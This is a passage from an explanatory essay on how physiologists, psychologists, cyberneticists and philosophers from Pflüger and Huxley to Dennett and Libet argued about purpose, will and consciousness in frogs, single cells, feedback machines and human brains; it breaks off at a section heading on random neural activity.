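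Early reports often described a frog only as "decapitated". Klein finds that physiologists agreed fairly easily about the facts once they recorded exactly where they had cut. In 1871 the physiologist William Rutherford reported that Pflüger's original experiment still worked when he cut below the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brain, so that only the spinal cord could be responsible. The table simplifies the results James later collected.

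| What the frog has left | What it does | What it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord only | Wipes away acid, often changing feet if necessary | Breathe, turn over or move about |
| Cord, medulla and cerebellum | Breathes, crawls, turns over, jumps and swims weakly | Climb a tilted board |
| Everything except the hemispheres | Moves normally when prompted and avoids obstacles | Seek food or, with few exceptions, move unprompted |
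| Whole nervous system | Hunts, flees and starts moving by itself | |

These results separate two abilities that normally occur together. A frog with only its spinal cord can still switch to a different means to the same end, at least when wiping, while self-initiated action largely disappears when the hemispheres are removed. A frog without hemispheres can escape from under a jar, but it will starve with food in front of it. Whether such a frog has a will depends on which of these abilities we think a will needs.

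### Huxley's conscious automata

T. H. Huxley, a biologist and prominent defender of Darwin, drew a very different lesson from the frog in an 1874 lecture in Belfast, which appears in *Animal Automatism and Other Essays*. He begins with a man whose spinal cord has been severed in the middle of the back. The man feels nothing if someone burns his feet, but his legs draw up if someone tickles his soles. His cord therefore produces coordinated and useful movements of which he is not conscious. Huxley infers that if a man's cord is not conscious, a frog's is unlikely to be. He then describes a frog with a severed cord that wipes acid from its side with one foot, and uses the other if someone holds the first. He says that a whole frog that could reason could not act more purposively, yet he calls this one "a mere insensible machine".

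The weak point of the argument is the man's testimony. His brain controls his speech, so when he says that he feels nothing in his feet, he cannot report any feelings that the lower part of his cord might have. Huxley admitted that logic could not refute someone who believed in such feelings. He appealed instead to a legal maxim that we should treat what does not appear as if it did not exist. That is a sensible rule against inventing invisible minds, but Pflüger and Lewes thought that the cord's consciousness did appear, in the headless frog's wiping movements. Huxley could apply his maxim only if he had already decided that purposeful behaviour was not evidence of consciousness.

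He also argued that injuries to the front of the brain abolish consciousness in people, so consciousness probably depends on that part. Lewes replied in 1877 that this doesn't make it the only organ involved. Destroying the medulla stops breathing, but breathing also requires the lungs. Lewes's point is fair, but it shows only that the cord might contribute to consciousness, not that a severed cord is conscious by itself.

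Huxley's most remarkable evidence concerned a French sergeant, whom he calls F. A bullet had fractured his skull at the battle of Bazeilles. For four years he had had attacks lasting fifteen to thirty hours, during which he showed no sign of pain from pins or electric shocks. He drank vinegar as readily as water, but also dressed himself, rolled cigarettes and walked around obstacles after feeling them with his hands. When he seemed to be looking for sheet music, his doctor, Mesnet, gave him rolled-up pages from a novel, and F. sang three songs perfectly.

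During another attack, F. began a letter to his general on the top sheet of a pile of paper. Mesnet pulled the sheet away after a line or two, and F. continued on the next sheet as though nothing had happened. Mesnet kept doing this until F. signed an otherwise blank page. F. then appeared to reread the letter, and made corrections on the blank page where the words would have been.

Huxley thought nobody could prove whether F. was conscious during these attacks, but that the frog justified assuming F. was a machine. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because Huxley had based his claim about the frog's severed cord on a paralysed man's report that he felt nothing, whereas F.'s injury was to the brain. F. also moved his lips as he reread the letter, which could equally suggest a vivid dream.

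Huxley rejected Descartes's view that animals feel nothing. He thought consciousness was too complex to have appeared suddenly in human beings, and he pointed out that other vertebrates have less developed versions of the same brain structures. But he denied that their consciousness does anything. In a passage James quotes, he compares it to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting the machinery. He thought the same was true of people, and that the feeling we call volition does not cause a voluntary act but only signals the brain state that does. "We are conscious automata", he concluded. Philosophers now call this position epiphenomenalism, meaning that the body produces conscious experiences but they never affect the body.

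A conscious automaton is aware and behaves purposefully, but its awareness has no influence on its behaviour. Huxley escaped Lewes's dilemma by accepting that purposeful behaviour is never evidence of consciousness having an effect, even in a healthy person. The evidence from the frog does not require that conclusion. If a severed cord can wipe away acid without awareness, then awareness is unnecessary for wiping. It might still make a difference where it is present, just as eyes are useful in daylight even though people can find their way around a familiar room in the dark.

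James thought that arguments like these could go on for ever. One side assumes that the spinal cord is unconscious and concludes that mechanism may also explain the brain's intelligence. The other assumes that consciousness explains the brain's intelligence and concludes that the cord must be dimly conscious. As he put it, you can "either level up or level down", and the frog's behaviour is compatible with both.

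### Romanes and learning

The physiologist and naturalist George Romanes wanted a stricter test that would exclude the frog's reflexes and still recognise minds in animals. In *Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind*, an extract from his book *Animal Intelligence*, he says that nobody attributes a mind to rivers or wind because they are too unlike us and always do the same thing in the same circumstances. A living thing that seems to choose is a better candidate, but apparent choice isn't enough, since the heart adjusts its beat without any choice, and a man with a broken back pulls his feet away from a pinch he does not feel.

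Romanes proposed learning as the sign of mind. An organism passes his test if what happens to it during its life leads it to respond in new ways or change its old responses. He reasoned that reflexes depend on inherited machinery, which produces a fixed response to a particular stimulus, and that heredity cannot have provided in advance for changes an individual makes to this machinery during its life. For example, a puppy that avoids a stove after being burnt by it cannot have inherited a reflex for avoiding that particular stove.

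Romanes's test is harder to pass than Pflüger's. To show learning, a frog would have to use its remaining foot sooner on later occasions because its stump had failed before. The standard version of the experiment ends when the frog first switches feet, so it can't show whether the frog learned. Romanes's criterion is also a problem for Lotze, who attributed the headless frog's skill to its earlier training. By that criterion, such training would itself have been evidence that the frog had a mind while it was whole.

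But learning may be mechanical too. Romanes himself left open whether mental adjustments are "quite as mechanical" as reflexes, in the sense that a chain of physical events produces them. Huxley had already compared a singer who learns a song to a musical box set to a new tune, with a change in the brain corresponding to the song. Descartes had similarly supposed that when animal spirits flow through certain pores in the brain, they stretch them and so pass through more easily the next time.

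The difficulty is that heredity, though it cannot have specified each thing the puppy will learn, may have supplied a mechanism that changes with use. People's feet wear a path across a field without anyone planning its route, and the field has no mind. Romanes would exclude the field because it is not a living organism. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also means that his test could not be used to judge whether a machine that learned had a mind, since the machine would fail before anyone examined its behaviour.

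### James's filings and Romeo

James's criterion for mind is whether something can change its path to reach a fixed end. In the first chapter of the *Principles*, he compares iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. With nothing in the way, both move straight towards their object. If somebody covers the magnet with a card, the filings press against it for ever instead of going round its edge. Their path is fixed, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accidents. Romeo would climb a wall built between him and Juliet, or find another way round it, because his end is fixed and he can change his path indefinitely.

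James makes the same contrast with air bubbles and a frog, which both rise towards the surface when under water. Under an inverted jar full of water, the bubbles collect at the top and stay there, while a healthy frog searches until it finds its way down and out under the rim. From such cases James takes his "mark and criterion of the presence of mentality", which is the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to reach them.

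The frog's detour is better evidence of a mind than simply avoiding an obstacle. A river also flows round rocks on its way to the sea, and may rise behind a dam until it spills over, yet Romanes and James would both deny it a mind. But a river never climbs a hill to reach lower ground on the other side, whereas the frog under the jar swims down in order to get up, moving away from its goal for a time because the direct route has failed. This may mean that some idea of the goal is guiding it, but a frog that swam about at random whenever it met glass would eventually get out too.

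James knew that a useful result does not prove that anything aimed at it. Plants grow and animals digest in ways that benefit them, and most people attribute this to automatic mechanisms. He therefore asked whether we must believe that an action took place for the sake of its result. This test is stricter than asking whether the action was useful, but harder to apply, because an observer sees the action and its result and has to infer the purpose.

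James acknowledges this difficulty himself in the next chapter. A man hurrying to catch a train hears the conductor's call and runs, stumbles and puts out his hands, and blinks when a cinder gets into his eye. Only the running is fully voluntary. Yet all the movements suit their purpose, so an outside observer who relied on this might think that intelligence guided them all. James first used the criterion to mark out roughly what psychology should study, and it was good enough for that. It is much less reliable for deciding whether a particular movement is conscious.

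James had better arguments against Huxley's automata. In his chapter on the automaton theory, he reasoned that a simple nervous system does a few things reliably, while a complicated one can respond to slight differences in its surroundings but may easily go wrong. He compared the complicated brain to a pair of dice, and argued that consciousness would be useful if it could load them in the animal's favour. He found it suggestive that we are most conscious when we hesitate, for example before a dangerous leap, and least conscious in habitual actions that need no guidance.

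James also asked why harmful things generally hurt and beneficial things generally feel good. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this, since an animal that enjoyed suffocating would soon die. If feelings have no effect, an animal could enjoy being burned and survive just as well, provided that its body still pulled away. An epiphenomenalist can reply that laws of nature make certain brain states produce certain feelings. But then the match between pain and harm is a coincidence, so James's argument makes Huxley's view less plausible without refuting it.

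### What James concluded about the frog

When James introduced his criterion, he declined to say whether Pflüger and Lewes had drawn the right conclusion. In the *Principles*, he first describes the frog as if it were a machine. A frog left with only its spinal cord wipes away acid so regularly that he compares it to a jumping-jack, a toy whose legs twitch when someone pulls its string. Even a frog without hemispheres seems to contain "no incalculable element", whereas an intact frog that feels a hand may jump, struggle or swell up and sit still.

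After reviewing later experiments on frogs, birds and dogs, James softened this contrast. He concluded that all nerve centres are in one respect mechanisms, and probably also are, or once were, organs of consciousness. On his account, a conscious centre develops a will when it prefers some sensations to others, remembers the preferred ones in their absence and connects them with the movements that brought them about. He thought that even the spinal cord "may possibly have some little power of will in this sense". But he suggested that evolution has moved the more adaptable functions up to the hemispheres, leaving the cord more automatic and perhaps increasingly soulless.

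This brought James closer to Pflüger than to Huxley, although he was much less confident than Pflüger. It is also hard to reconcile with his chapter on the will, where he argues that nobody can perform a movement voluntarily for the first time, because to will a movement we must foresee it, and we can foresee it only if it has already happened to us involuntarily. The raised-leg experiment impressed people because the frog could hardly have made that movement before. If the whole movement was new, by James's rule the frog did not will it. He could answer that the frog was combining smaller movements it had made many times, but the spinal cord would still need to remember them, and wiping away acid does not show that it does.

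By the end of the century, most physiologists had sided with Pflüger's opponents. The Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon included the experiment in a 1911 laboratory manual, where he told students that purposive movements are not necessarily intended and that the frog was probably repeating movements from its earlier life. This was essentially Lotze's explanation, and Cannon gave no new evidence for it. Klein argues that no experiment had decided the issue. He says the assumption that behaviour needs no conscious control became a convention of the field because researchers who looked for reflexes kept finding things to explain. His account of why the physiologists stopped arguing is plausible, but he also thinks that such assumptions are neither true nor false. That is harder to accept about the frog, because there is a fact about whether the acid hurt it.

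## Purpose in simple organisms and feedback machines, 1890–1987

A headless frog still has a spinal cord, so Pflüger and Lewes could point to nerve tissue that might be conscious. From about 1890, biologists had much the same argument about caterpillars and about single cells, which have no nerves. Engineers joined in during the Second World War, while trying to build machines that could follow moving targets.

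### Loeb's caterpillars and Jennings's Stentor

The German-American physiologist Jacques Loeb thought that much apparently purposeful behaviour consisted of tropisms, which are forced movements towards or away from something such as light. In spring, for example, young caterpillars of the brown-tail moth leave their nest and climb to the tips of the branches, where the first leaves are opening, as if they knew where to find food. Loeb thought they were only following the light. He argued that when more light reaches one side of a caterpillar, the muscles on its two sides pull unequally and it turns. Once it faces the light, the pull is equal and it crawls straight ahead. He put hungry caterpillars in a glass tube with one end towards a window. They crawled to the window end and stayed there until they starved, even with leaves a short way behind them.

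On a tree, light and leaves lie in the same direction, so a caterpillar's movement doesn't show which of them it is seeking. When Loeb separated the two, the caterpillar followed the light, which is good evidence that it was not looking for food. The result is much weaker evidence for his broader view that physics and chemistry would explain animal conduct in general the same way.

The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings thought that even a single cell could do more than react by simple tropisms. *Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism just visible to the naked eye. It anchors itself with mucus and beats rows of tiny hairs, or cilia, to draw food into its mouth. In work published in 1902 and 1906, Jennings described repeatedly releasing carmine, a red powder, onto the same cell. It bent away, then changed the beat of its cilia, then contracted onto its anchor,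 and finally let go and swam off. A simple tropism should produce the same response each time, but the cell's response changed when the irritation persisted.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, explain how this work fell into disrepute. Two behaviourists, Reynierse and Walsh, tried to repeat it in 1967 but could not obtain the right species, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*. This species strongly prefers to swim, and it swam away whenever the carmine reached it. Scientific American suggests that they may have thought the species didn't matter, because behaviourists attributed differences in behaviour to the environment.

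The 2019 team obtained *S. roeseli* from a pond at an English golf course. Carmine rarely irritated their cells, so they used pulses of tiny plastic beads in water containing a little sodium azide, a poison. The cells varied a lot, and few went through the whole sequence. But all 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent away or changed the beat of their cilia. Among cells that contracted and also showed one of these milder responses, the milder response came first in 40 of 44 cases.

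The last step was surprising because after each contraction a cell was about as likely to let go as to stay attached, however often it had already contracted. About half the cells would therefore leave after one contraction, half of the rest after the next, and so on. This does not fit very well with the idea that a cell leaves because everything else has failed, since repeated failure ought to make it more likely to leave.

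The order of the earlier responses is better evidence for Jennings, but Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that azide may have built up from one pulse to the next. If so, the cell may just have been responding more strongly to a stronger irritation. The constant odds of detachment count against this explanation for the last step but not for the earlier ones. The acid on Pflüger's frog raised a similar problem.

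Dexter and colleagues describe the sequence as a form of decision-making, and they expect to find its mechanism in the cell's membrane and the layer beneath it. The membrane produces electrical pulses like those in nerve cells. If they are right, Jennings described the cell's behaviour correctly, and it has a physical explanation, as Loeb held.

### McDougall's marks and Tolman's rats

In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (first published in 1908), the British psychologist William McDougall held that purposive behaviour is quite unlike any mechanical process, and that persistent striving is the clearest difference. He reserved "volition" for a narrower class of cases, typically those in which a person's whole personality supports a weaker, more ideal desire against a stronger, coarser one. A frightened man who keeps a dangerous promise shows volition in this sense. But McDougall thought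 that such efforts differ from an animal's striving only in complexity, and that we could arrange examples of both on a scale with no sharp break.

He later drew up a list of marks by which an observer could recognise purposive behaviour. In his *Outline of Psychology* (1923) they are roughly these:

1. The movement is to some degree spontaneous.
2. It continues after the stimulus that started it has stopped.
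3. It changes direction while it continues.
4. It ends when it has brought about a particular kind of change.
5. The animal prepares for that change before it happens.
6. The behaviour becomes more effective with repetition.
7. The whole animal takes part, while a reflex involves only a part of it.

The third and fourth marks largely repeat James's criterion, but the others make the list much harder to satisfy. A frog with a spinal cord but no brain changes feet, but it moves because acid is still on its skin, and it uses only its legs. A dog hunting for a rabbit that has gone out of sight seems to show all seven marks. It keeps looking when there is nothing to see, searches in different places, gets ready to pounce and stops when it has the rabbit.

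McDougall believed that behaviour of this kind revealed a mind. But his list, like the earlier signs of mind, doesn't justify inferring what the dog feels from what an observer sees.

One view is that purpose lies in the behaviour itself. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry set out to study purpose as an objective phenomenon, although his working definition still referred to what the agent expects. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who had taken Perry's classes at Harvard, developed the idea in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). A rat in a maze tries one alley after another until it reaches the food, and on later days it gets there sooner. Tolman held that persisting until it reaches the food and learning better ways to get there are what make the rat's behaviour purposeful, rather than evidence of a hidden purpose.

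This let experimenters test for purpose. If the rat stopped running once the food was gone, food was probably its goal. Tolman did not need to know whether the rat was aware of being hungry, so finding a purpose in its behaviour no longer showed that it had a mind in the sense that mattered to McDougall. A machine that persisted and learned in the same way would also have purposes.

### The classification of 1943

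Such machines had precedents. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on feedback devices from water clocks onwards, opens with a report from 1624 of a furnace by Cornelis Drebbel that would keep a fire at any chosen heat. In the 1940s, people began to describe such devices and living things in the same terms. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces this change to wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

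With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published a short paper that became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. It proposed studying the thing's output and how this related to its input, without looking inside. It then divided behaviour in four steps.

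| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thing supply the energy for its output? | Active | Passive, as with a thrown stone |
| Can we interpret the action as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless, as with a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal guide the action while it is going on? | Feedback, as with a homing torpedo | No feedback, as with a snake's strike |
| Does the action anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, as with a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive, as with an amoeba following a source |

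Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggested that other mammals might manage only low-order predictions, which might partly explain why human behaviour looks so different.

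In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not count a clock as purposeful because, although it runs in an orderly way, its hands do not move toward any final position. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so hitting a target is not part of how it works. A torpedo that seeks its target, by contrast, has a purpose they called "intrinsic".

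On this account, the torpedo gets its purpose from negative feedback. The gap between where the torpedo is heading and where the ship is determines what the rudder does at every moment. If the ship is 10 degrees to the left of the torpedo's course, the steering gear turns the torpedo left, and the rudder straightens as the gap shrinks. If the ship then changes course, the gap grows again and the torpedo follows.

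Negative feedback removes an old objection to talk of purpose in science, which is that purpose seems to make a future event, one that may never happen, the cause of a present one. A torpedo guided by negative feedback turns toward a ship because of how far off target it is at that moment. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore used "teleology" to mean purpose controlled by feedback, and held that a completely determined machine could have it.

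They also used a medical example to suggest that the main job of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is to regulate feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that corrects its course too strongly overshoots, corrects too strongly the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Similarly, when a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more as it nears the mouth and the water spills.

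Loeb had used tropisms to explain purpose away. Rosenblueth and colleagues instead classified the tropisms of single-celled organisms as purposeful behaviour that uses feedback but not prediction. Loeb's caterpillar fits the same description, since it turns until the difference between its two sides disappears. Loeb could have accepted this mechanism and still denied that it should be called a purpose.

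"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" bases the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. A person lifting a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth but doesn't choose which muscles to contract. This is a convincing description of willing from the inside, and it is the paper's reason for calling purpose a fact and not just an interpretation. Yet the paper attributes purposes to torpedoes entirely from the outside, a tension that bears directly on the will criterion. It reports that no unique qualitative difference between organisms and machines had appeared so far, but a difference in awareness could hardly have appeared in a study that chose to look only at inputs and outputs.

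### Taylor's objection and the reply

The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that a motionless object surrounded by moving ones would count as behaving, because its position relative to them changes. He also questioned the definition of a goal as a final condition in which a thing reaches a "definite correlation" in time or space with something else. He took "correlation" in its ordinary sense, to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship.

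On that reading, it takes very little for behaviour to count as purposeful. A firework rocket burns its own fuel, so its behaviour is active. If it comes down on a neighbour's shed, it has reached a definite position relative to the shed, but hitting the shed was not its purpose. The authors could reply that the rocket receives no signals from the shed, since they said that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. But they also had a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, which included a snake's strike at a frog, so it is not easy to tell what their definition requires. They most likely meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog before it strikes but gets none during the strike.

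Feedback may also occur in objects that have no purpose. Taylor restated the idea as behaviour whose effects act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. A marble at the bottom of a bowl seems to fit this description. If it rolls up the side, its new position makes gravity pull it back, yet few people would say the marble is trying to reach the bottom.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the original paper. Their best example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if a suitable mechanism were driving it instead of a person.

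The man on the road should dodge in either case, and he can expect the car to follow. But the example works partly because we know what a driver would be trying to do. It shows that a mechanism could reproduce the car's movements, which Taylor could accept while denying that the mechanism wants to hit anybody. He went on to explain purpose by the agent's beliefs and desires. He allowed these to be unconscious, since a man whose chair collapses had presumably believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair. So Taylor did not require awareness of every purpose either. He did require an agent who believes and wants things, and the dispute about machines is roughly about whether they can do so.

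Israel Scheffler raised another difficulty in 1959. A cat may crouch for an hour in front of a hole with no mouse in it. The cat seems to have a purpose, but an absent mouse cannot send it any signals. An engineer might say that the cat compares its situation with some internal record of mice. That would probably help, but it means looking inside the cat, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had set out to avoid in 1943.

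### Powers's test for a controlled variable

The American control theorist William Powers had a more precise way to tell the marble from a thing with a goal. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) proposed disturbing a variable that a system might be controlling and comparing the result with what we would expect if the system were not controlling it. If something cancels most of the disturbance, the system may be acting to keep that variable where it is.

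If a cold night would cool an unheated room by 8 degrees but cools a room with a thermostat by only 0.5, the furnace has opposed the cold by making up the other 7.5. But a marble pushed up the side of a bowl with a force that should move it 3 centimetres, given the slope, moves the full 3 centimetres. Nothing other than the slope has resisted the push, so by this test nothing is controlling the marble's position.

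Suppose a furnace responds smoothly, adding *G* degrees of warmth for every degree the room has fallen. Let *D* be the drop in temperature that the cold would cause by itself, and *e* the actual drop. Then *e* = *D* − *Ge*, which gives *e* = *D* / (1 + *G*). With *D* = 8 and *e* = 0.5, *G* is 15. Engineers call *G* the loop gain, and the larger it is, the less a disturbance changes the room's temperature.

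Powers turned the comparison into a stability factor, *S*, for variables that fluctuate over time. One can write it as

*S* = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance).

He calculated the expected variance by adding the variances that the disturbance and the system's own output would each produce, as if the two were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the observed variance will match the expected variance and *S* will be about 0. *S* is negative if the output opposes the disturbance and positive if the output makes it worse.

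If the figures above for the room are typical spreads over many nights, the cold contributes 8 degrees and the furnace 7.5, which combine to an expected spread of √(8² + 7.5²), or about 11. The observed spread is 0.5, so the ratio of expected to observed is about 22 and *S* is about −21. The marble has no output of its own, so its expected and observed spreads are both 3 centimetres and *S* is exactly 0.

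This test requires us to choose a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and the result depends on that choice. We allowed for the slope of the bowl when we predicted how far the marble would go, but we did not allow for the furnace when we predicted how far the room would cool. If we had counted the furnace as part of the room's physics, we would have predicted 0.5 degrees and found no control there either. The marble would have looked very well controlled if we had compared the bowl with a flat table.

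The boundary need not be arbitrary, though. Under the 1943 distinction between active and passive behaviour, the furnace is active because it burns its own fuel, while the marble is passive because it returns using only energy from the push. Powers added a second check. A system can control only what it senses, so blocking its sensing of the variable should end the control. A thermostat wrapped in a thick blanket will let the room get cold before it turns on the heating, whereas the marble has no sensor to cover.

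This check also shows which variable a system controls. If somebody holds a candle under the thermostat, the furnace stays off and the room gets colder. The thermostat was keeping its sensor at 20 degrees, and the room stayed warm because the sensor was usually at room temperature. Powers generalized this into the rule that control systems control their inputs, not their outputs. He thought earlier writers had missed it because they described machines from their users' point of view.

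He tested people by having them move a handle to keep a bar of light level on a screen, while a computer added a random disturbance that they could not see. In effect, the bar's position was the handle's position plus the disturbance. Practised subjects kept the bar within about 2 per cent of the screen's full scale. The handle's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance, with a correlation usually stronger than 0.99, but had almost no correlation with the bar's position. Someone watching only the handle would have seen it jerk about at random and had little chance of guessing the goal.

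In a harder version, four bars moved independently and a single handle affected all of them. Powers asked subjects to pick one bar and hold it steady. For a bar the subject controlled, as in the earlier runs, *S* was typically between −4 and −9. For the other bars it was close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. Subjects lost control when a strip of cardboard covered the chosen bar, but not when it covered the others. They could also control more abstract features, such as the distance between two bars or the angle that three of them formed. Powers counted sixteen such possibilities, and neither the screen nor the handle determined which one the subject would choose.

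With this test, an observer can identify a purpose without asking anyone about it, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had not achieved. Powers thought that people and thermostats differ in one respect. Every control system compares its input to a value called the reference signal. A person sets a thermostat's reference signal from outside by turning a dial. In an organism, internal processes set the signal, and Powers called this inner signal a purpose. An internally set purpose is closer to a will of one's own than anything in the 1943 paper.

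It is easy to give a machine an internal reference signal. A timer can lower a thermostat's setting at night, and a program could pick one of Powers's sixteen features and hold it constant. Powers reported that in one of his tracking experiments, a computer model with three levels of control performed indistinguishably from a real subject except for its first move. This supports his theory of how people control things, but it also means that his measurements could hardly be used to distinguish an aware subject from a program. One could object that the program's purpose came from the programmer, but *S* contains no information about where the signal came from.

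### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the question of which systems really have goals was badly posed. In essays collected as *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up, as we do with a falling stone. We can assume that it will work as its designer intended, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it ought to do to reach those goals, given its beliefs.

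A chess computer is the usual example. Few players could predict its next move from its circuits or program, but a player can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so expect it to save its queen. This works whether or not the computer is aware of the game. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way has beliefs and goals in the full sense, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it does.

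This seems to let even more things count as having goals than Taylor feared. We could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already in the right place. Dennett discussed this example and replied that the lectern doesn't count because we could predict its behaviour just as well without mentioning beliefs or goals. A thermostat is a marginal case, since talking about what it wants is slightly convenient for somebody who doesn't know how it works. With a person, mentioning beliefs and goals helps enormously. Researchers who measure goals in AI systems have since developed statistical versions of this kind of comparison.

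How much an observer gains by predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance, might depend on who the observer is. Dennett imagined Martians who knew enough physics to predict a stockbroker's every movement from the particles in his body. They would not need the intentional stance, but it would be odd if the stockbroker lost his beliefs when they arrived. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. The broker could place the same order by telephone or letter, in countless physically different ways, and only someone who saw what he wanted would see what these had in common. This is a good reply. It treats goals as patterns in behaviour that anyone could in principle find, whether or not they need them to make predictions.

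It does not tell us whether such a pattern comes with a will in Reid's or McDougall's sense. In the earlier example of the car on the road, we can use the intentional stance to predict that the car will follow the man if he crosses to the other side. The prediction is equally good whether the car is controlled by a human driver, an automatic pilot or somebody steering by radio from a mile away. In the radio case, most people would say that the person with the transmitter has a will and the car does not, and a wider look at the evidence would reveal the transmitter. The automatic pilot is a harder case because we could attribute the purpose to nobody else, except perhaps the engineer who built it, who may since have died.

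Dennett would say that if we know how well the intentional stance predicts the automatic pilot's behaviour, and over how wide a range of situations, we know everything about its goals. That seems reasonable if "goal" means what it meant to Tolman. But for someone who thinks that willing includes being aware of what one is doing, it remains an open question whether the automatic pilot wills anything, because the stance was designed to work without answering it.

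## Conscious intention and the brain, 1965–2026

Powers and Dennett relied on behaviour that anyone can watch. Human subjects can also report when they felt themselves decide to act. From the 1960s, researchers could compare such decisions with recordings of the brain and ask whether the feeling of willing comes before or after the brain begins a movement.

### The readiness potential

In 1965 the German researchers Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke asked people to make a movement whenever they liked, and recorded electrical activity at their scalps by electroencephalography (EEG). The participants had to leave at least 15 seconds, but not much more than 25, between movements, according to Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*.

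The brain activity that precedes a single movement is hard to pick out from everything else the brain is doing. Researchers who study the brain's response to a flash of light can line up many recordings at the flash and average them. A self-initiated movement has no such cue, so Kornhuber and Deecke lined up their recordings at the movement and averaged the activity before it. Unrelated activity is as likely to be high as low at any given moment, so it tends to cancel out, while anything that regularly precedes the movement remains. The average showed a slow negative drift in voltage that began a second or more before people moved. Kornhuber and Deecke named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential, and took it as a sign that the brain was planning, preparing and initiating a voluntary act.

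Their method uses only stretches of recording that end in a movement, so it cannot show how often the same drift occurs without being followed by one. This limitation later became important.

### Libet's clock

The American physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know when people become aware of willing a movement. In his 1983 experiment, participants watched a spot circling a clock face and made a simple movement, such as flexing a wrist, whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge, intention or decision to move, terms Libet used interchangeably. According to *Against Unconscious Volition* (Bayne, 2024), the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but participants reported becoming aware of their decision only about 200 milliseconds before it.

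Libet concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously, but he did not give up free will. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), he thought that a person who becomes aware of the coming movement can still veto it.

One objection is that the participants had consciously decided to move when they agreed to do the task, long before the readiness potential began. *The performance of mind* (2026) defends this view, arguing that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Pierson and Trout (2005), in *What is Consciousness For?*, similarly suggest that each movement was a whim that carried out an earlier decision. This explains why the participants moved at all, but not why they moved at a particular moment, which is what Libet had timed.

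People may also be poor judges of when an urge begins. Libet found that they could time a touch on the skin to within about 50 milliseconds, but a touch starts abruptly and an urge may not. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026) adds that when people report an intention after acting on it, the action may shift the reported time closer to the action. Participants would then have been aware of their intention earlier than they said, and the gap between the start of brain activity and awareness would be smaller than it looks.

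### Neurons that change before the reported decision

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) repeated Libet's experiment with twelve such patients, recording from 1,019 neurons. The patients pressed a key whenever they felt the urge, and reported deciding to do so about 190 milliseconds beforehand.

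In the last 400 milliseconds before the reported decision, 128 of 760 neurons on the inner side of the frontal lobes (17 per cent) changed their rate of firing, compared with 8 per cent in the temporal lobes. Fifty-five of the frontal neurons had already changed a full second before the decision. Some fired faster and others slower. The changes were most common in the supplementary motor area, a region that helps to prepare movements.

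Fried and colleagues then trained a computer program to tell activity shortly before a reported decision from activity a second or two earlier. Using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, the program was right in more than 80 per cent of cases as early as 700 milliseconds before the decision, compared with about half for guessing. The program judged trials one at a time, so the early activity was not just a product of averaging many trials.

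The figure of 80 per cent overstates how well one could predict a particular person's decision, because the program pooled neurons from different patients as if they all belonged to a single brain. With 37 neurons recorded together in one session, it reached 73 per cent half a second before the decision. Every trial also ended in a key press, so the study, like those of the readiness potential, can't show how often the same activity occurs without a movement. Fried and colleagues suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined activity of these neurons crosses a threshold, but they leave open whether the neurons cause it.

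### How random activity can produce a slow rise

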